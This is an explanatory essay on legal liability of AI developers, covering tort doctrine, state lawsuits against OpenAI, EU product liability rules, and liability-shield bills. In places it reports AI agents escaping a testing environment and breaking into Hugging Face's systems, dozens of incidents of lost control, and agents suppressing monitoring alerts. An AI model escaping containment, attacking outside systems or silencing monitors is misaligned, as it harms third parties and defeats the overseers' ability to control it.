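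The rule could be very important for AI agents because when agents break into a company's systems, the costs may consist of staff time, investigators' fees and lost sales, and a court might not regard copied data as damaged property. Another claim, trespass to personal property, can cover interference with a computer, but the California Supreme Court held in 2003 that the interference must damage the machine or impair its functioning. The main federal hacking statute lets some victims sue over such costs, but it requires intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face.

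In the example from the accident model, a $5 million precaution prevented $8 million a year in expected harm. If 80% of that harm is purely financial and the rule excludes it, the precaution saves the developer only $1.6 million, so the developer skips it. The rule then has the same effect as a liability shield, without AI companies having to request one. Much of the damage Amodei fears from a takeover of the internet would presumably be purely financial.

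Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims over content that other people post. Courts distinguish such content from a service's own design. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reports that a judge in Los Angeles allowed testimony about the design of social media platforms, but held that companies could not be negligent merely for letting certain content appear. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer can't easily attribute them to another author. Section 230 is an even worse fit for an agent that breaks into a server, because the agent isn't publishing anything.

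Developers have relied more on the First Amendment. Character.AI argued that the amendment barred all of the claims against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The argument has resurfaced in a suit against OpenAI by a woman whose husband died in the Florida State shooting. She says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers her reply to the defense. If higher courts eventually accept the defense, it would give developers strong protection from claims over what a model writes, but little from claims over what an agent does.

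The last common defense, which also covers jailbreaks, is misuse by a third party. It usually fails if the risk of that misuse is the reason the company's conduct counts as careless. A landlord who leaves the front door broken cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. The defense is therefore weak for a developer that tests whether criminals could use its model to plan attacks. It does not help if the agent acted without a human attacker, as in July.

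### Lawsuits that don't need an injured plaintiff

State governments can avoid many of these problems because they often don't have to prove that anyone suffered a loss. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, combining negligence and strict liability with consumer protection and public nuisance claims. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states sued on October 14. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, Bernard and Hendrix report. Iowa added a separate count over testing autonomous agents.

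In the most direct legal test of the July incident, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco on November 16 under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by the whole community. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

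Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could bring far larger penalties because a court may count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties counted this way against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. But a company can avoid penalties for misleading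 the public by describing its safety accurately, without improving it.

The court order may matter more than the damages. A judge could, for instance, require better isolation of test systems or closer monitoring, and OpenAI would have to comply regardless of how much it might owe. The judge would then be setting one company's safety standard through a lawsuit.

Public nuisance is a risky basis for such an order. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made former lead paint manufacturers pay to remove paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it refused to extend nuisance law to the sale of a product.

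OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a fair political complaint but a weak legal defense. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Hand held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. If every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI would also have more difficulty arguing that the problem was unforeseeable.

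On November 12, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They made the much larger demand that the court stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that this suit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems.

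Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, and the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. A court may therefore hear their case, but it is much less likely that a trial judge would halt a large part of an industry based on disputed forecasts while Congress is debating what to do about it.

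### Executives' warnings as evidence

The nonprofits quote the companies' leaders against them. Amodei said in 2025 that AI's future had a one in four chance of going "really, really badly," and Musk told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction." Courts generally allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it, so a jury could hear statements like these.

Such warnings could help a plaintiff show that a company failed to take reasonable care, which depends on the risks it should have anticipated. A company that has described a risk in public can hardly claim ignorance of it. For the same reason, a warning about criminals weakens the misuse defense. The warnings could also help a plaintiff seek punitive damages. One ground for these in California is conscious disregard for other people's safety, which a plaintiff can support by showing that the defendant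 understood the danger and went ahead anyway.

A warning is more useful as evidence when it closely matches what happened. A remark about the end of civilization doesn't establish that OpenAI should have expected its agents to escape a specific testing environment in July. Records of earlier escapes would be far better evidence. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. But some of his evidence dates from after July, including OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. That later evidence supports his request for an order covering future conduct more than it proves what OpenAI knew before the attack.

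Warnings can also help the defense. If a state accuses a company of hiding danger, the company can point to its chief executive's public statements about danger. A clear warning may defeat a customer's claim that they were not told about a risk, although it does not protect a third party who had no way to avoid the product.

This use of warnings could discourage companies from giving them. American courts usually refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise delay them. No general rule protects a company that publishes a frank assessment of its own model before anything goes wrong. If publishing such assessments mainly gives plaintiffs evidence, lawyers will advise against it. The warnings also make lawsuits easier to win, which is a difficulty for critics who regard them as a scheme to escape lawsuits.

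### The European Union's new product liability rules

American trial judges are still deciding whether software is a product. The European Union settled the question in 2024 with its revised Product Liability Directive, which defines software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Constantin presents it as the choice Sacks recommends, which is liability instead of an approval process. The comparison is only partly right, because the EU also regulates the most capable models directly through its AI Act.

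Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning after release, and any cybersecurity rules that apply to it. Liability is strict, but the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive makes each of these easier to prove than ordinary rules do.

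First, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. Then the court presumes that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

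If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. Another presumption, which seems well suited to AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court then presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive, a company has a defense if it never placed the product on the market, or if the defect probably didn't exist when it did. It loses the second defense if the defect came from software, updates or missing security updates under its control. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defense. Developers of opaque models will probably rely heavily on this argument. A company cannot use a contract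 to exclude its liability to the injured person, and it remains fully liable even if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
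| Medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work | Yes |
| Destruction or corruption of data not used for work | Yes |
| Purely financial loss | No |
| Breach of privacy or discrimination, without other damage | No |
| Any loss suffered by a company | No |

A family like the Raines would be much better off under these rules than under most American law. The rules would not help a company in Hugging Face's position, because it is not an individual and the agents that attacked it came from an internal test, not from a product on the market.

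The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of the claims in the lower half of the table. It covered fault-based claims, including those brought by companies. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those claims therefore remain under the national rules of the 27 member states, without the directive's help on proof.

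EU countries must pass laws to implement the Product Liability Directive by December 9, 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. The new protections may therefore start later in some countries than in others.

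### American bills that would widen liability

Several proposals in Congress would change who can sue an AI developer, but none is law. The oldest is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley introduced in September 2025. Bloomberg Government reports that it would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue the developers. If passed, it would settle whether a chatbot is a product, which would mainly help plaintiffs like the Raines.

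Interest moved toward third parties after the July attack. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, where Hawley promoted his coming bill, senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A prison sentence can deter an executive even if the company could never pay damages for the harm, but prosecutors normally have to prove a guilty state of mind, which is difficult if the agents acted on their own.

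A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would clarify when developers are liable for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan's draft is aimed at the largest gap in current law. But to help a business that has lost only money, a statute would have to override the economic loss rule and establish that the developer owed the business a duty.

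The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft combines liability with regulation, as Shavell recommends for this kind of risk.

State legislators have worked on narrower problems. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* surveyed bills pending in January 2026. A Michigan bill would let minors and their guardians sue for damages, including punitive damages, over chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm or violence. A Florida bill would let them recover up to $10,000 per violation, and a Minnesota bill would let people sue businesses that don't tell customers they are talking to an AI. Fixed sums like these make small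 claims worth bringing, but the bills would not help victims of a rogue agent.

The federal proposals have a better chance after the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January will have to be reintroduced. It would then need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which would require at least four Republicans even if the Democratic caucus were united. It would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

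## The forms a liability shield can take in legislation

Other bills would narrow liability instead of widening it. They differ so much that the label "liability shield" is little guide to what an injured person would lose.

Suppose an AI agent wrecks $10 million worth of equipment at a water company because the agent's developer tested it carelessly. Without a shield, the water company recovers $10 million if it proves negligence. The table shows what the company could recover under each form of shield.

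| Form of shield | What the water company can recover from the developer |
|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nothing |
| Damages cap of $2 million | $2 million |
| Safe harbor for certified or transparent developers | Nothing if the developer met the conditions, otherwise $10 million |
| Rule that compliance proves reasonable care | Nothing for negligence if the developer followed the safety rules, but possibly $10 million in strict liability |
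| Bar on private lawsuits | Nothing, though the government may fine the developer |
| Protection from liability for users' misuse | $10 million if the agent acted on its own, nothing if a criminal directed it |
| Preemption | Whatever federal law still allows it to claim |

A cap may cover all damages or only some. Many states cap noneconomic damages, which compensate for losses such as pain and grief. Such a cap would not affect the water company, but it could remove most of a family's claim over the death of a child, because a child has no salary to replace.

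Compliance rules also vary in strength. A legislature can treat compliance as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which ends the negligence claim. Or it can create a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes the developer took reasonable care until the victim produces evidence that it didn't. Neither version necessarily affects a strict liability claim.

If the law protects developers from liability for misuse, the victim can still sue the criminal who misused the AI, but criminals are often hard to find and seldom have enough money to pay $10 million in damages.

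### Safety rules that leave lawsuits intact

A safety rule doesn't reduce liability unless a legislature or a court gives it that effect. American courts normally treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may find that evidence insufficient. The regulation then sets a minimum standard while lawsuits remain possible, as Shavell recommends.

Federal car safety law leaves a manufacturer that meets a federal standard open to liability under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, which include negligence and much of product liability. A jury can therefore decide that a car's fuel tank was dangerous even if the car passed every required crash test.

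Illinois has taken a similar approach to AI. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire independent auditors every year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that state officials enforce these duties and that the law includes no private right of action.

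If a safety law has no private right of action, private parties cannot sue a developer merely for skipping a required audit. Someone injured by the developer's model can still sue for negligence, and Illinois courts generally accept a breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence.

The audits could make such lawsuits easier to win. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which also covers the Illinois law, explains that auditors must describe any material failure to comply and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary, but a plaintiff who can obtain the full report has an expert's list of the developer's material compliance failures.

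### Illinois SB 3444

Earlier in the same session, in February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced a real shield, SB 3444, with OpenAI's support, as PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes. Of the bills, SB 3444 best fits Bessent's complaint about a liability exemption.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) protects companies that train frontier models from liability. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations or its computing cost exceeded $100 million. The shield covers only what the bill calls critical harm, which is defined by both its size and its origin.

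To meet the size test, the harm must include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. To meet the origin test, the model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- through conduct of its own, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it

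If a bridge collapsed because engineers relied on a model's faulty calculation, the developer would probably have no protection, however many people died, because humans made the decisions. July's break-in at Hugging Face meets the requirement about the harm's origin but did far too little damage to qualify. The internet takeover that Amodei fears could meet both requirements.

The developer loses the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so executives' public warnings could help a plaintiff prove it. Ordinary negligence does not remove the protection, so a developer that should have noticed a danger but didn't would owe nothing.

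The developer must also publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol must summarize the developer's testing, risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, cybersecurity, monitoring after release, and process for deciding when a model needs another assessment. The report summarizes the test results and what the developer did about the risks it found.

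These duties are light. The bill sets no minimum quality for the protocol, and a developer may redact trade secrets. The developer must state whether it uses outside assessors, but it need not use any. Read literally, the bill requires the developer to follow the protocol only until release, so a developer that described a good monitoring system and never ran it might keep the shield.

A developer can avoid even these duties in several ways. It can skip both documents if it doesn't reasonably foresee that the new model differs materially, in capability or risk, from one it has already evaluated. It can comply with another state's similar law instead. If it has already produced a similar protocol, it can also qualify by agreeing to the safety requirements adopted under part of the EU's AI Act, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, even if the agency doesn't conclude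 that they are safe.

California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. If a court had found that law similar enough to qualify, those companies would have gained the Illinois shield simply by complying with it, and Illinois would have given up its residents' claims for very little in return.

The size threshold can leave a developer owing less when its AI does more damage. Suppose a developer meets the publication duties but carelessly releases an agent that attacks banks on its own. The developer may owe $900 million if the agent does $900 million in property damage, but owes nothing if the damage is $1.1 billion, because the shield applies only above the threshold.

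This also weakens the incentive to limit damage. If a faster shutdown system would reduce the harm from such an attack from $1.6 billion to $800 million, building it would raise the developer's potential bill from zero to $800 million. A developer that deliberately let an attack grow would probably lose the shield for recklessness, but one that never thought of building a faster shutdown system would keep it.

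If SB 3444's shield applied to the $10 billion harm in the accident model, a developer that could pay in full would no longer have a reason to buy the monitoring system. A developer with only $2 billion would not have bought it even without the bill. The bill would therefore weaken incentives most at the richest companies, where the threat of a lawsuit over a very large harm is most credible.

SB 3444 made little progress. The bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times. On May 22, with no committee vote taken, the Senate returned the bill to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go. BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it in committee in July, and it will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027 unless legislators pass it before then.

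One day after Cunningham introduced SB 3444, his colleague Mary Edly-Allen proposed nearly the opposite. Her bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), sets out how people could sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. She was also the Senate sponsor of SB 315, the bill that became law.

### Ball's case for a safe harbor

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI for part of 2025, makes the fullest argument for a shield in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes that a government commission license several private organizations to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. In exchange for volunteering and passing, a developer would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.

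The protection would not cover a developer that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. Developers would also remain liable for their own use of their models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a secure environment inside the company and harms outsiders, so OpenAI would have had no protection in July.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, although an electricity company may have to pay if a badly maintained power line starts a fire. He thinks lawsuits over misuse are especially unsuitable for AI because liability often depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and people could use general intelligence for almost anything. He imagines a world of apes in which someone sells water that gives the drinker human intelligence. Ball doesn't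 think the seller should be liable for everything the drinkers then do with that intelligence.

The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks. A phone company doesn't write the fraudster's script, and it mostly can't identify a fraudulent call without listening in. An AI developer trains its model to refuse some requests and can monitor how customers use it. Developers also test for many misuses before release, so those misuses would be foreseeable in the ordinary sense. The comparison works better for open-weight models.

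Ball has a stronger argument about the quality of court decisions. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms, and most cases settle or fail before trial, so they set no precedent. He reports that victims receive only about half of the compensation in American tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. A developer might learn more about reasonable care from a competent auditor than from ten years of settlements.

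Auditors competing for business might lower their standards to attract developers. Ball's answer is to let the commission revoke a negligent auditor's license, which would remove protection from every developer it certified. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax auditor, because they could lose their own shield after another client's disaster. But officials might hesitate to punish several companies for the failings of one, and Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt instrument.

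He also suggests a version that would protect developers only when the harm was below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, they would have either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This is the reverse of SB 3444, and it is much better for deterrence because developers could still be sued when their carelessness did the most damage.

Joining would be voluntary, and a developer could leave at any time. In Hyperdimensional's *Putting private governance into action*, Ball calls the scheme "all upside" from a developer's point of view. An essay in The Dispatch argues that developers will accept audits only if lawsuits seem worse. Improving liability law would then make the audits less attractive, which gives the scheme's supporters a reason to keep the courts unpredictable.

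### What happened to California's SB 813

California considered a bill much like Ball's proposal, State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers. The first version went further than Ball's paper. If a private body had certified an AI system, nobody would have been liable for injuries or property damage the system caused, except for intentional misconduct. This would have protected developers, the businesses that used their systems, and even users, whether or not the harm involved misuse.

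The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this kind of shield as near-total immunity. The committee's staff imagined a company that buys a certified system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

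The staff also argued that a certified developer would have little economic reason to do more than the certificate required. They said SB 813 set a maximum for safety, whereas SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a minimum. A business that used a certified system would have a further reason not to look for dangers, since it could lose its protection only if someone proved that it had caused harm intentionally.

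The accident model supports this objection, but less strongly than the staff suggested. Under negligence, developers already have no reason to look for precautions that courts don't know about, so certification removes no incentive to find them. Certification does more harm when the certifier's standard is too low, because it prevents a court from deciding after an accident that the developer should have done better.

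Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' association, similarly argued that the shield would make a difference mainly when a certifier's standards were bad, because a developer that had followed good standards could already tell the jury so. This is a strong objection to immunity, though it overlooks the value to a developer of knowing in advance what a court will accept.

McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A victim suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, so the presumption would have changed little beyond giving the developer something official to show the jury. Even this version stalled in May 2025, when the Senate Appropriations Committee held it, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

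The bill returned in 2026 without its central bargain. The version before the Assembly committee in July created voluntary safety standards, under which failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the final bill became law on September 9, three days before Amodei published his essay. The official summary of the enacted bill no longer includes a presumption of reasonable care.

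The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for approving independent organizations that assess AI models. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. Because a good assessment brings no legal protection, developers will have to decide whether it is worth paying for. It might still reassure customers or persuade a jury, but a bad one could help a plaintiff.

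### The RISE Act

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would create a federal safe harbor for AI developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it in June 2025. A developer would be immune from civil liability for a model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client.

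The disclosure conditions are stricter than those in SB 3444. The developer must publish a model card describing the model's training data, test results and limitations. It must also publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including those that users normally can't see. It may redact a trade secret only if it is unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the model's known weaknesses.

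A developer has 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it misses the deadline and the delay causes harm, it loses its immunity. It also has no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct.

Sen. Cynthia Lummis denied that her bill created blanket immunity. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) presents the bill as a way to keep professionals responsible for the advice they give. Holding professionals responsible makes sense when they can catch the model's mistake. If a model recommends ten times the safe dose of a common drug, the doctor should notice, and a doctor who doesn't may be liable for malpractice.

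But a careful doctor would still miss some of the model's mistakes. Suppose a model misses a faint tumor that most radiologists would also miss. The radiologist wasn't negligent, and the developer is immune unless it was reckless, so the patient can't recover damages from either. Of the three, only the developer could have made the model better at finding tumors.

The immunity also covers claims by people who are not the professional's clients. If a licensed engineer uses a model to design a bridge and an error makes it collapse, the developer appears to be immune from claims by the drivers on it. The bill would not affect the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, or claims over agents that attack strangers' computers, because it overrides state law only for errors in professional work. It also preserves claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

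The American Institute of Physics's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction.

### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Sacks warned about an approval process that would supersede product liability. Two Supreme Court cases about medical products show when this can happen.

In 1996, a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review for medical devices. A federal statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the duties behind a negligence or strict liability claim count as state requirements. A jury that found the design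 defective would in effect be demanding a safer catheter than the one the FDA had approved, so the claims against the manufacturer failed.

The Court still allowed claims that a manufacturer had broken the FDA's rules. It had also ruled in 1996 that lawsuits could proceed over devices the FDA had cleared only because they resembled older ones. That review averaged about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval, and it didn't establish that a device was safe.

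In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Supreme Court rejected the preemption defense. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan and the drug entered an artery. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against the method of injection, and Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved the label. The Court upheld her judgment of about $6.7 million because Congress had not written a preemption clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen its warning without waiting for permission.

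Two years later, the Court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs. Federal rules require these companies to copy the brand-name label, so they couldn't have strengthened the warning on their own.

An AI approval law could follow either approach. If Congress copied the device statute, a person injured by an approved model would lose most claims about its design. Without a preemption clause, those claims would probably survive as long as developers could still add safeguards after approval. But if a regulator had to approve every update, a developer might defeat the claims by arguing, like a generic drug maker, that it was not legally free to make the model safer. Ball's paper notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly, so this issue would come up often.

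Congress can reduce the risk of creating an unintended shield by stating in a safety law that compliance does not affect common-law liability, but this does not always work. The federal car safety law includes such a statement, yet in 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a claim that Honda should have put an airbag in a 1987 car, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint and the lawsuit would have interfered with that choice. An AI regulator that deliberately let developers choose among several safeguards might likewise create a liability shield without Congress having voted for one.

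### Preemption proposals for AI

Most proposals to preempt state AI laws target regulations rather than lawsuits, but their wording can affect whether they block lawsuits too. The word "requirements" in the device statute covered Riegel's claims. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a boat safety statute preempting any state "law or regulation" did not block a common-law claim over a motor without a propeller guard.

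In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, with an exception for general laws that treated AI the same way as comparable systems. States could still have enforced ordinary negligence law, because it applies to everyone, but not a special liability statute for AI developers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

Ball also drafted a federal bill that year, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which protects the right to sue more clearly than his private governance proposal does. The bill combines transparency rules for frontier developers with a three-year "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. One of its stated purposes is to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of governing AI. It shows that Congress could stop states from writing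 separate AI rules and still let their residents sue.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft preemption legislation. An executive order cannot abolish state tort law. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but Illinois, other states forge* that by June 2026 some states, including Illinois, were increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

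White House recommendations to Congress, published in March 2026, would preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens but let states keep enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud and those protecting consumers and children. Most common-law claims would presumably survive as general law.

Two other recommendations make this less certain. One is that states should not regulate AI development. If Congress enacted this as a ban on state "requirements" for how companies build models, developers could cite *Riegel* to argue that the ban also blocks design-defect claims.

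The administration's other recommendation is that states should not penalize developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. If "penalize" covers only fines, victims could still sue. If it also covers damages, the recommendation would shield developers from liability for misuse, and more broadly than Ball's shield, because developers wouldn't have to pass an audit to qualify. The recommendation, which could therefore become a liability exemption, came six months before Bessent told Congress not to give the labs one.

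## What AI companies have asked lawmakers for

Bessent's claim that the labs want a liability exemption is partly true of OpenAI and largely untrue of Anthropic. OpenAI asked the White House for "liability protections" in March 2025 and supported Illinois's SB 3444 a year later. Anthropic opposed that bill, and in June 2026 it proposed that obeying federal safety rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

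Bessent also told the House committee that the labs were offering to slow down if the government gave them "a waiver on liability," Bracken reports. On CNBC the following week, he said the labs had tried this "last week," according to Pringle. But the waiver Bracken quotes from Amodei's plan was an antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. Bessent either confused the two kinds of waiver or had OpenAI's earlier requests in mind.

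Many of the companies' proposals are hard to classify because they impose new safety duties on developers but also preempt state law, and the preemption may reduce what a developer owes after an accident.

### OpenAI

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency would set safety standards and could revoke a company's license for breaking them. Altman did not ask for legal protection in exchange. When Senator Hawley suggested a federal law that would let people harmed by AI sue its makers, Altman replied, "Can't people sue us?" He thought existing laws already allowed such lawsuits, and said clearer laws would be good.

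By August 2024, OpenAI had become warier of state law. It opposed California's SB 1047, which would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm, and argued that Congress should handle frontier AI safety.

In March 2025, after the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for liability protection. Lehane (2025), writing as the company's vice president of global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Companies that joined would help officials stay informed about AI's risks and capabilities. In return, they would get threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations" on frontier model security. Lehane cited California's SB 1047, which the governor had already vetoed, as an example of such regulations.

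The word "including" makes it unclear how much OpenAI was asking for. It may have wanted relief only from state safety statutes, in which case an injured person could still have sued for negligence. But OpenAI listed preemption as only one of the protections it wanted, and Lehane also complained about the uncertainty that "some state-based liability regimes" create. That suggests he had lawsuits in mind too, though he may have meant legislation like SB 1047, which was arguably one of those regimes.

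To get the protection under OpenAI's submission, a company would only have had to take part in the partnership, whereas Ball's safe harbor would require a developer to pass an audit. In an interview quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane suggested that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, could run the partnership and review models that companies volunteered.

Illinois bill SB 3444 would have freed a developer from liability for the largest disasters if it published safety documents and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI's support for the bill became widely known in April 2026. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the bill's approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. The safety documents might reduce that risk, but this does not explain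 why a developer that publishes them should also escape liability for carelessness.

Two law professors criticized the bill in the same article. Weil called it "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that victims of highly dangerous activities don't usually have to prove intent or recklessness.

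Two months later, OpenAI's stated position had changed. Its blueprint for federal legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), recommends that liability rules preserve accountability for severe harms and not provide "blanket safe harbors from responsibility." Khan (2026) points out that the blueprint appeared one day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. It was therefore OpenAI's opening position in an ongoing negotiation.

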